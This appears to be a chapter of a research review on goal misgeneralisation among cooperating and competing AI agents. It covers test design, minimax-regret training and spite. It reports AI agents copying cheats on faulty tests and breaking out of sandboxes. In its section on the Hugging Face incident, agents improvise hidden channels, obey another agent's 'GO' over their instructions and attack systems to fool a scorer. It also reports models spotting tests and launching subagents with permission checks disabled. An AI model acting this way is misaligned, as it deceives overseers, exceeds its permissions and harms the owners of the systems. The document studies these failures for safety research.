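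The habit seemed to depend on an agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

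Timely warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Whether any of this is goal misgeneralisation depends on how the developers trained the models, which the experiments cannot reveal. If training rewarded only honest solutions, and these nearly always passed the tests, "get the work accepted" would have earned almost the same reward as "solve the problem within the rules". A faulty test would then be a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If training sometimes rewarded cheating, the reward itself was faulty.

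### Ideas and cooperation that spread

Other kinds of influence are easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They used an automated search to find messages that spread well, then planted them in one of six agents working on a shared coding project. A message promoting the supremacy of AI over humans took hold among Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and many messages lost their original content as they passed along a chain of agents. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune to these messages.

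Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their results are compatible with Vaid's because the two studies tested different things. An agent would have to abandon its task to embrace AI supremacy, but it can use a cheat to finish the task. Bad conduct probably spreads most easily when it serves a goal the agents already have, and copies that share a proxy goal would all be receptive to the same conduct. Anderson also suggests caution because researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among deployed agents.

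Good conduct can spread through the same channels. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team, with teammates debating each move before voting on it. A single agent trained on cooperative arguments raised its team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When that agent could vote but not argue, cooperation reached only 38%, so persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The effect partly persisted when the researchers replaced three of the trained agents with untrained ones. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the starting level of untrained teams.

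One agent's influence also crossed between models. A trained Qwen agent raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%, so mixing models does not by itself prevent one agent's conduct from spreading. An agent trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

How agents communicate also matters. In a trading simulation where agents met only in pairs, the untrained agents didn't deal noticeably better with one another until about half the population had been trained.

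Even persuading agents to cooperate can hurt their team. Hsing and colleagues excluded arguments for retaliation from their training data. Against a team that always defects, cooperating loses 6 points in an ordinary round, while defecting loses 3. An owner who wanted the best score for its own team would not want an agent to persuade the others to keep cooperating against such an opponent.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

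In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests found ways to message one another and together broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Copies of one internal research model did most of this, though agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents worked on the same tests and read the same improvised message board, so their failures were unlikely to be independent.

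OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the messaging to training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channels during training, and OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from the training with the tool. That would fit the pattern of goal misgeneralisation. The goals "work with other agents" and "work with other agents when authorised" call for the same behaviour when the tool is available, but for different behaviour when an agent is meant to work alone.

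The agents may have learned to defer to one another in the same way. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover this. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. In subagent training, where one agent assigns work to others, obeying such a message would usually be right. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making agents defer to one another. In its own account, OpenAI attributes only the agents' communication to multi-agent training, and lists their adoption of other agents' goals as a separate problem.

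An independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had worked together on the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some agents also helped others to their own detriment, volunteering for risky experiments and ending their own runs early so that the group could learn something. An agent that pursued only its own score would have little reason to do this. An agent trained in teams that share one reward might, though this is an inference and not a finding of the investigation.

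There are several rival explanations:

- **Faulty rewards.** OpenAI's technical report says that training reinforced the improvised communication after it appeared, and sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their environment. To that extent the training signal was wrong, even if generalisation started the behaviour.
- **Impossible tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test problems. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck may have worked together simply because it helped them cheat. Cotra found that most of those attacking Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.
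- **Selection.** Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may have given them an excuse more than a motive. Some agents that did find the board refused to take part.
- **Missing safeguards.** OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it gives customers. With its production instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This shows how much their conduct depended on context, but not where their goals came from.

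The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is weaker for the learned deference than for the unauthorised communication, where OpenAI examined the training runs and found where the behaviour began. Anderson adds that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, through public code repositories. If Anthropic uses similar subagent training, that could explain both cases. Anderson would find it more worrying if the agents had instead learned, from training on difficult tasks in general, that cooperating helps them achieve their goals.

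## Testing how an agent's goal will generalise

After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, investigators have to infer the agents' goals from whatever happened, whereas a tester can choose the situations. To reveal a goal, a test has to put the agent in a situation where different goals would lead to different choices. It also has to rule out the possibility that the agent chose badly because it lacked the ability to do better or misread its instructions.

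Agents sometimes misread the task they are given. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs given as penalties to keep low. When the researchers divided every penalty by ten and wrote the instructions in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misunderstand the numbers and maximise its penalties. Someone who saw only its moves might have inferred that its goal was to be penalised.

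### An example test

Suppose an agent has always shown restraint in the repeated lake game, where the chance of another season is 0.9 and later partners can read its record. Its designers want it to maximise its own company's long-run payoff. As explained earlier, the same record fits an agent that wants the highest joint payoff, copies its partner or likes punishing defectors. It also fits an agent that wants to look cooperative to outsiders and otherwise takes as much as it can each season. Four changes to the game can separate these goals:

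- The agent learns that this is its last season with this partner.
- The agent learns that nobody except its partner will ever know what it did.
- The partner overfishes once because its scales were faulty. It will keep the peace if the agent lets this pass, and overfish for good if the agent retaliates.
- After an anonymous last season in which the partner overfished, the agent can pay a fee to take 3 points from it.

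As before, w is the value the agent places on a point of harm to a defector.

| Goal | Last season, anonymous | More seasons likely, anonymous | Partner's accident, on the record | Fee of 1 to take 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own long-run payoff (intended)** | Overfishes | Restrains | Forgives | Refuses |
| **Joint payoff** | Restrains | Restrains | Forgives | Refuses |
| **Looking cooperative to outsiders** | Overfishes | Overfishes | Forgives | Refuses |
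| **Copying the partner** | Restrains | Restrains | Retaliates once | Refuses |
| **Own payoff, plus punishing defectors** | Overfishes | Restrains | Retaliates if w is above 0.76 | Pays if w is above 1/3 |

The tester has to vary the horizon and anonymity separately. If later partners can read about the last season, overfishing in it gains the agent 2 points but may lose it 20 later, because a new partner that reads the record may always overfish, leaving the agent with 10 points instead of 30. Every agent in the table would therefore hold back in that season. An agent that overfished anyway would probably have misunderstood the game.

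The fee measures w, which training did not determine. An agent with w = 0.5 would forgive the accident, as the intended agent would, but would also pay 1 point to take 3. If it pays 1 but refuses to pay 2, w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The offer has to come at the very end, because an agent that wants only its own payoff might pay earlier to deter its partner. Repeating the offer with a partner that never overfished would show whether the agent is hostile only to defectors or to everyone.

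Three checks help test the other explanations. The tester can check ability by explicitly telling the same agent to maximise its own payoff. If it still holds back in the anonymous last season, its earlier restraint there is weak evidence about its goal. The tester can check beliefs by asking what the agent expects its partner to do and who it thinks will find out. An agent that holds back because it doubts the promise of anonymity may still have the intended goal. The tester can check for misreading by rewording the game, swapping the order of the options and replacing the fish with something else. A choice that changes with the wording is poor evidence of a goal.

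Repeating the same prompt adds less evidence than independent trials would, because it mostly tests the same wording again. Suppose an agent with any of these goals makes the wrong move 10% of the time. If the trials were independent, four restrained choices in the anonymous last season would favour the joint-payoff goal over the intended one by 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561, to 1. The test is also limited to the goals that somebody thought to put in the table.

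### Predicting the goal from the training

The example test examines a finished agent, but developers would also like to know before training which goal a training plan will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, tries to predict this for agents in small mazes. Each agent went through one or two training stages, and in each stage it learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers first studied 108 agents, each with a different training history. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

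The agents were fairly consistent in choosing between two objects, even though their training had not specified how to choose. A single score for each object predicted an agent's preference in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, ignoring near-ties. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

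An agent that had learned to value a feature in stage one still valued it after stage two, even if the second goal lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

The prediction method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the agent is more likely to go for objects with higher values. The method then simulates training. For example, practice on a red cross raises the value of red crosses up to a fixed level, and other objects gain value according to how similarly the network treats them and red crosses. The researchers estimated the similarities from the data, using one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents in an enlarged sample.

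Suppose an agent trained only on red crosses enters a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. With the paper's fitted values, the formula predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in about 58% of episodes, the red ring first in 9% and neither in 33%.

The method correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases with a clear preference, or 79.0% after the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct in 77.3% and 71.7% of cases, respectively. These figures come from the data used to fit the method, but it was almost as accurate on training histories not used for fitting, with an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.368 for random guessing.

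None of the mazes contained another agent. The results suggest that an agent trained first in cooperative teams and then in competitive markets might keep some of its team goals, but nobody has shown this with the method. Applying the method to games would be harder because a co-player responds to the agent, unlike a red cross in a maze. The study also used only one type of network and one training run for each training history.

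### Unfamiliar partners

Research on unfamiliar co-players goes back to Melting Pot, a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents whose second version came out in 2022. It separates the rules of a game from the population playing it, so a tester can change the partners while keeping the rules fixed. The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

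Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Each team wrote the code around the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better model. The agents played in five kinds of text-based story:

- friends choosing a pub together;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
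- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were in the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out the others' customs. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners.

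The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. The average was 0.426. They ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and only five did clearly better than the organisers' baseline "rational agent". Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. The agent that won the final among the top entrants had ranked only fourth by Elo in the previous round, so the ranking depended partly on who else was playing.

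Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues think the teams may have overfitted their agents to them. That would be a failure to generalise, but not clearly goal misgeneralisation. The agents often lost track of their task or acted inconsistently with their own code, which Smith and colleagues often attribute to the small model's limitations.

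The design also makes the contest a weak test of goals. Smith and colleagues chose situations in which an agent does well for itself only by finding ways for everyone to gain. An agent that wants its own payoff and one that wants the highest joint payoff should therefore act alike. The contest included some uncooperative partners, with whom the two agents could act differently. A test of goals would need many more scenarios with such partners, along with some in which an agent gains by cheating.

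### Why simple games mislead

A prisoner's dilemma is an easy way to create a situation in which an agent gains by defecting, but the agent's behaviour in the game may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons. Famous games appear in training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them. Language models also respond to details of wording that make no difference to the game. And an agent that isn't very strategic may cooperate because it hasn't noticed that it would gain by defecting, which could falsely reassure its developers.

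More complicated scenarios avoid some of these problems but make it harder to tell whether an agent is cooperative or merely good at reasoning. Testers can also keep the game simple and change the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong. For example, if the payoff for overfishing alone were 2 instead of 5, restraint would be the best response to a partner that restrains. An agent that correctly expected its partner to restrain but still overfished might be repeating the textbook answer to a different game.

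The complaint about unstrategic agents relies on research from 2024 and is now weaker, since newer models can run a simulated business for a year and corner a rival's supplies. A fourth problem, that models may recognise a test and behave differently, has become more serious. In more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox (the barrier around a test environment), Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the newer model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising that it was being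 tested.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing agents for separate properties instead of testing whole scenarios. These properties include spite, trustworthiness, the ability to predict others and how easily others can exploit the agent. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property across many different tasks, and separately study how the property affects groups. They would then check their predictions in simulated scenarios. This approach suits the study of goals, because punishing others in ten unrelated tasks is much stronger evidence of a goal than retaliating once in a single scenario. The foundation concedes that the results might depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and that overlooking a property could undermine the analysis.

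### Recognising strategies

A program can also identify an agent's strategy from its moves. Huynh and colleagues generated artificial games from four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. They trained a neural network to tell the strategies apart, and it was about 94% accurate even when 5% of moves were random errors. They then applied it to games between language models, keeping only classifications with over 90% confidence. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for both GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 (46.5%). Unconditional defection was more common when the instructions were in Arabic or Vietnamese.

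The 94% measures how well the network recognises strategies it was trained on, not how often its labels are right for a language model, which may be following none of the four. Short games are also ambiguous. If both players always cooperate, three of the four strategies look identical, so Huynh and colleagues had to allow several labels for some games.

A scripted partner can resolve this particular ambiguity. Suppose the partner defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and defects in the third:

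| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Even a correct label for an agent's strategy would not identify its goal, since agents with different goals can all play tit-for-tat. But a tester who recognises the strategy can work out which goals remain possible, and then try a situation where those goals would lead to different behaviour.

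### What system cards cover

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card of September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, puts its multi-agent tests in the chapter on capabilities, and they measure how well agents work together on tasks. The section headings of its alignment assessment cover lying, helping with misuse and evading safeguards. None mentions groups of agents, though a test under one of those headings could still involve several agents. Monitoring of Anthropic's own use of the model found very rare cases in which it launched subagents with their permission checks disabled.

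Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 also lists coordinating several agents among its capability tests. Vending-Bench, which Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 reports, comes closer to testing conduct, because the agent has to deal with suppliers whose interests differ from its own.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test addresses one cause of the incident, the impossible tasks, but the announcement's description of it does not mention messages from other agents, which also contributed.

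### From one agent to a group

Developers now run very large groups of agents. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. Even a test that perfectly measures how one agent behaves alone can't establish how such a group will behave. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but usually copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and the agents in the off-switch game bypass their manager only when they are together. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another.

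Small sampling errors can also matter a lot when cooperation depends on a threshold. In the stag hunt described earlier, the other agents stop cooperating once more than one sixth of the population always defects. Suppose a developer samples 100 agents from a large population, tests each one alone and finds 15 that always defect. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. At 15%, agents that cooperate can expect 2.8 points each, but at 18% the other agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 1 point. To tell 15% from one sixth with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test about 1,800 agents.

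Testing every possible group isn't practical either, so developers have to choose which ones to test. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a model can appear more than once, even ignoring who has which role. The resident and visitor scenarios are a sensible start, because they show how an agent behaves among its own copies and among strangers. A tester could also add defectors one at a time to find out how many it takes before cooperation breaks down.

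### Looking inside the model

If testers could read a goal directly from a network, they would not need to guess which situations would reveal it. Researchers have made some progress in simple cases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* cites 2023 work by Ulisse Mini and colleagues, who found circuits related to an agent's motivation in a maze-solving network. Developers also examine the internals of large models, and in its September card Anthropic uses such analyses to judge how far to trust its own alignment tests. These analyses could help with models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so testers can't rely on that reasoning alone.

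No one seems to have had comparable success in reading an agent's goals towards its co-players, and finding the relevant information inside a network would not be enough. An agent that punishes only to deter and one that enjoys hurting defectors both need to predict how much a punishment will hurt, so both networks might represent the partner's losses. A researcher could tell them apart by altering that representation during an anonymous last season, making the partner's loss appear larger or smaller. If the agent's willingness to pay the fee rose and fell with the apparent loss, that would be good evidence that it valued the harm itself.

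## Training methods that reduce the risk

When a test reveals a situation in which the intended goal and a mistaken one lead to different behaviour, developers can train agents on that situation. Minimax regret, the most thoroughly studied remedy, automates this process. An algorithm searches for the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, and the agent trains on them. Other methods change which games agents play, let agents ask for help, or continue training after deployment. Most of the evidence that these methods prevent goal misgeneralisation comes from single agents.

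### Minimax regret

Ordinary training maximises an agent's average reward over a fixed mix of situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary picks situations that make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make it as small as possible. The regret of a policy π in a situation θ is

G(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

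where V is the expected total reward, measured by the intended goal, and π′ can be any policy. The aim is to find the policy whose largest regret in any situation is smallest.

Let α be the share of training situations that are distinguishing by a margin C, and β the share after training. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training gets within ε of its optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each method:

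- **Ordinary training:** if α is no larger than ε, training may return a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards and falls more than βC short of the best policy for the intended goal.
- **Minimax regret:** every policy that training may return stays within ε of the best, whatever mix of the available situations it later meets.

Suppose 1% of situations are distinguishing during training and 90% are afterwards, with a tolerance ε of 0.02 and a margin C of 0.8. Ordinary training then permits a policy that falls more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 below the best after training. Minimax regret training keeps this shortfall within 0.02.

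The result for ordinary training follows from the earlier arithmetic, because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. Minimax regret rules this policy out because the adversary would choose only distinguishing situations, where the policy's regret is above 0.8. The agent in the theorem can see which situation it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum loses at most 0.02 in any situation, and therefore also on average over any mix. If the adversary is imperfect and its situations can fall short of the worst-case regret by up to 0.05, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.07.

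An adversary that looks for situations in which the agent earns little can end up choosing impossible tasks, because the agent earns little on those too. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach in a maze task, in most runs about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected had no solution, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes. A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing an impossible maze, which has zero regret because no policy could have done better.

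### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the corner** | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
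| **Cheese on a dish** | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| **Keys and chests** | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

One study compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. One samples mazes at random and keeps training on those with the highest estimated regret. The other, called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the mazes it keeps. In the corner mazes, every version of both methods avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. In the dish mazes, most of the regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did even after 1,500 million, though the regret-based methods took about twice as long per training step.

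Success depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret, which requires knowing the best achievable score. When the researchers gave ACCEL that score, it remained robust in all three mazes at every share they tested, down to one in 100,000. When ACCEL had to use the best score the agent had ever reached in a maze, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests mazes. Distinguishing mazes there had only three chests instead of ten, so the agent rarely scored well by chance, and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) offers a more effective estimate of regret, which improved the performance of all the regret-based methods it covers.

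The adversary can also amplify only the distinguishing mazes it finds. As these mazes became rarer, every method eventually failed except the version of ACCEL with the exact scores. With no distinguishing mazes in training, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

The theorems share this limitation. They assume that training can include situations that distinguish the two goals and reward the agent correctly in them, although developers need not know the proxy goal in advance. If every available situation is ambiguous between the two goals, as Friedl and colleagues define ambiguity, no choice of situations will separate them. An adversary that searches for unusual situations is also likely to reach some where nobody checked the reward, which would replace goal misgeneralisation with misspecification.

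### When the situation includes other agents

A co-player with a fixed strategy can count as part of the situation. In the lake game, ordinary training barely penalises needless retaliation if only one game in 1,000 has a partner that makes a mistake and is ready to make peace. A regret-maximising adversary would choose that partner repeatedly, and the agent would lose 16 points each time until it learned to forgive.

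However, an agent usually can't see its partner's strategy, and then there may be no policy with zero regret. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two agents each pick one of two objects simultaneously, and succeed only if they pick different ones. Some teammates always take the first object and others always take the second. If an agent can't tell which kind of teammate it has, its best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5 with either kind.

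Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for such cases. The upper bound on the loss rises by the difference between the lowest worst-case regret achievable in training and the lowest regret achievable after training. If the agent in the example later works only with teammates that take the first object, that difference is 0.5, so the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.52. Minimax regret also gives the agent no incentive to correct a wrong goal that loses it less than 0.5 elsewhere, because the correction wouldn't change its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could address this.

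Uncertainty about partners can make the agent more aggressive. Suppose an agent on the lake should maximise its own long-run payoff, and the adversary can choose either grim trigger or a partner that always restrains. An agent that restrains gets 30 against the partner that always restrains, when it could have had 50 by overfishing. An agent that overfishes gets 14 against grim trigger, when it could have had 30 by restraining. The agent minimises its worst-case regret, at about 8.9, by overfishing from the start with a probability of 5/9 and otherwise restraining throughout. An agent trained with minimax regret would therefore learn to overfish in more than half of its games with grim trigger. Developers could avoid this by leaving out partners that restrain whatever the agent does, or by letting the agent see its partner's record.

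Large regret is also a poor measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible agent does not separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. Suppose one agent earns 6 where the best possible result is 10 and using no agent would have earned 2. Another earns 0 where the best is 4 and using no agent would have earned 3. Both have a regret of 4, but only the second leaves people worse off. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose measuring catastrophe against the value people would have had without the agent.

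A co-player that learns creates a different problem, because its strategy depends on what the agent does. In the two-firm market, a lead-seeking agent has a regret of 4 against a rival that always produces 4 units, so training would penalise it. If the rival responds by producing less, the same agent earns more than a profit-seeker would. Holding the rival fixed during training helps by removing the reward for pushing it to cut output. But low regret against fixed rivals does not guarantee good results against rivals that adapt after deployment.

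### Choosing co-players as well as environments

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) extended regret-based training to two-player games. The method keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training and, for each copy, stores the environments where the current agent had the highest regret against it. The copies have to be frozen because regret estimates go out of date when the co-player keeps learning. A frozen copy's strategy is fixed, but it can still react to moves within a game.

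The method searches for environments and co-players as pairs because a weakness may appear only with a particular co-player in a particular environment. In an example by Samvelyan and colleagues, choosing the environment and the co-player that each have the highest average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4. Searching all the pairs finds one with 0.6.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, using 13 levels and 21 tracks that the agents had never seen. MAESTRO agents did better overall than agents trained with six combinations of existing methods, and they also beat specialists that had trained only on the level or track being tested. For two-player zero-sum games in which the players can see everything, Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment that the adversary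 uses.

These results involve several agents, but they measure skill and robustness, and Samvelyan and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralisation. They studied zero-sum games, where spite looks the same as trying to score well, and left cooperative and mixed-motive games to future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents the same method and notes that, with only one environment, it reduces to choosing opponents by regret instead of by how likely they are to win.

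Wang and colleagues applied the idea to cooperation, with an algorithm that generates teammates the agent works badly with. An unrestricted adversary can raise regret by producing saboteurs. Such a teammate works well with its own ideal partner, but if the agent does anything unexpected, it behaves so badly that nobody could succeed with it from then on. The agent learns little from this. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for competent teammates too, giving a weight λ to the score that each teammate reaches with its best partner. They prove that this score is then at least

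λ/(λ + 1) × R<sub>max</sub> + 1/(λ + 1) × R<sub>min</sub>

where R<sub>max</sub> is the highest score any teammate could reach with its best partner and R<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score a teammate could inflict on the current agent. If these are 10 and 2, a weight of 3 guarantees a score of at least 8. Because a teammate can be competent at the start of a game and sabotage it later, the full method applies the requirement in every state that arises during training.

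The resulting agents worked significantly better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained with earlier methods, in a cooking game and a cooperative food-gathering game. But requiring teammates to be competent may exclude the partners that would reveal some wrong goals. The sphere-following agent's proxy goal, "follow the partner", became visible only when its partner was a bad guide. An agent trained only with competent teammates could still learn that goal.

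Similarly, adding more partners to a training population won't help much if almost all of them reward the proxy goal. If an agent meets 200 guides equally often and one of them is misleading, only 0.5% of its training situations distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. In the maze experiments, ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% of situations to do so, though the thresholds could be quite different in a game with other agents. Choosing partners by regret would make the misleading guide appear more often.

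*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) bounds how far a policy's worst-case score can fall when real partners differ from training partners. If every real partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, a policy chosen for the best worst-case score in training scores at most εT²r/2 lower in the worst case with real partners, where T is the number of steps in a game and r is the largest reward per step. The guarantee weakens quickly as games get longer. With ε = 0.001 and r = 1, the loss could be up to 5 points in a game of 100 steps and up to 500 in a game of 1,000.

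### Changing the mix of games

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training that might make spite less likely. One is to select agents on absolute instead of relative performance. In the earlier example of sabotage between two agents, this would turn the saboteur's gain of 3 into a loss of 1. But this alone would not remove spite that works as a commitment device, since a lead-seeker whose goal is visible can outscore a profit-seeker even in absolute terms. They therefore also suggest removing games in which a player backs down when its rival becomes more aggressive.

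Another proposal is to replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm to others. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition between AI systems, such as debate. They would also filter the data that models imitate and instruct human demonstrators how to behave towards others. Agents could also get some reward for benefiting others, but too large a reward would itself teach an agent meant to serve one company to sacrifice that company's interests.

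Penalising spiteful behaviour directly is harder, because people want agents to punish others in some situations. An agent on the lake that never retaliated would get nothing from a partner that always overfished. Macé and colleagues say researchers still need to work out what counts as strong evidence of spite.

In a simple game, the shortest punishment that deters overfishing can serve as a benchmark. A player who overfishes once gains 2 points. With δ at 0.9, the offender loses an expected 1.8 points if one season of mutual overfishing follows, which is too little to deter, but two seasons raise the expected loss to 3.42, which is enough. After an accidental breach, two seasons of punishment followed by renewed cooperation are worth 26.2 points to each player, compared with 10 for endless punishment. Training could therefore penalise any punishment that lasts longer than two seasons.

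The penalty would have no effect if no agent ever broke the peace in training. Macé and colleagues suggest an adversarial search for situations that provoke conflict, which would produce such breaches. Developers would also have to include partners that are ready to make peace.

Macé and colleagues propose these changes but report no experiments on them. The closest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed business and adversarial training for this model, and Andon Labs then found no lying or attempts to control rivals. Because Anthropic removed a whole block of training, the result does not show which part mattered.

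### Would a less spiteful agent be exploited?

An agent that others know to be less spiteful may get worse offers. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game can see how much a responder dislikes unfair treatment. The proposer will offer just over 0.15 of the pot to a responder that would refuse anything less, and almost nothing to one that would accept any offer. Removing the dislike would therefore reduce the responder's payoff by about 0.15 of the pot per deal. If the proposer can't see the difference and offers everyone 0.10, a responder without the dislike accepts and gets 0.10, while one with it refuses and gets nothing.

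Macé and colleagues expect the real situation to be closer to the second case, because other agents may not know what shaped an agent's preferences, or may have committed to a strategy before they could find out. Macé and colleagues also think that reducing spite matters most if efforts to align AI have failed, in which case people would have less reason to mind that the agent gets worse deals. They consider the interventions moderately more likely to help than to harm.

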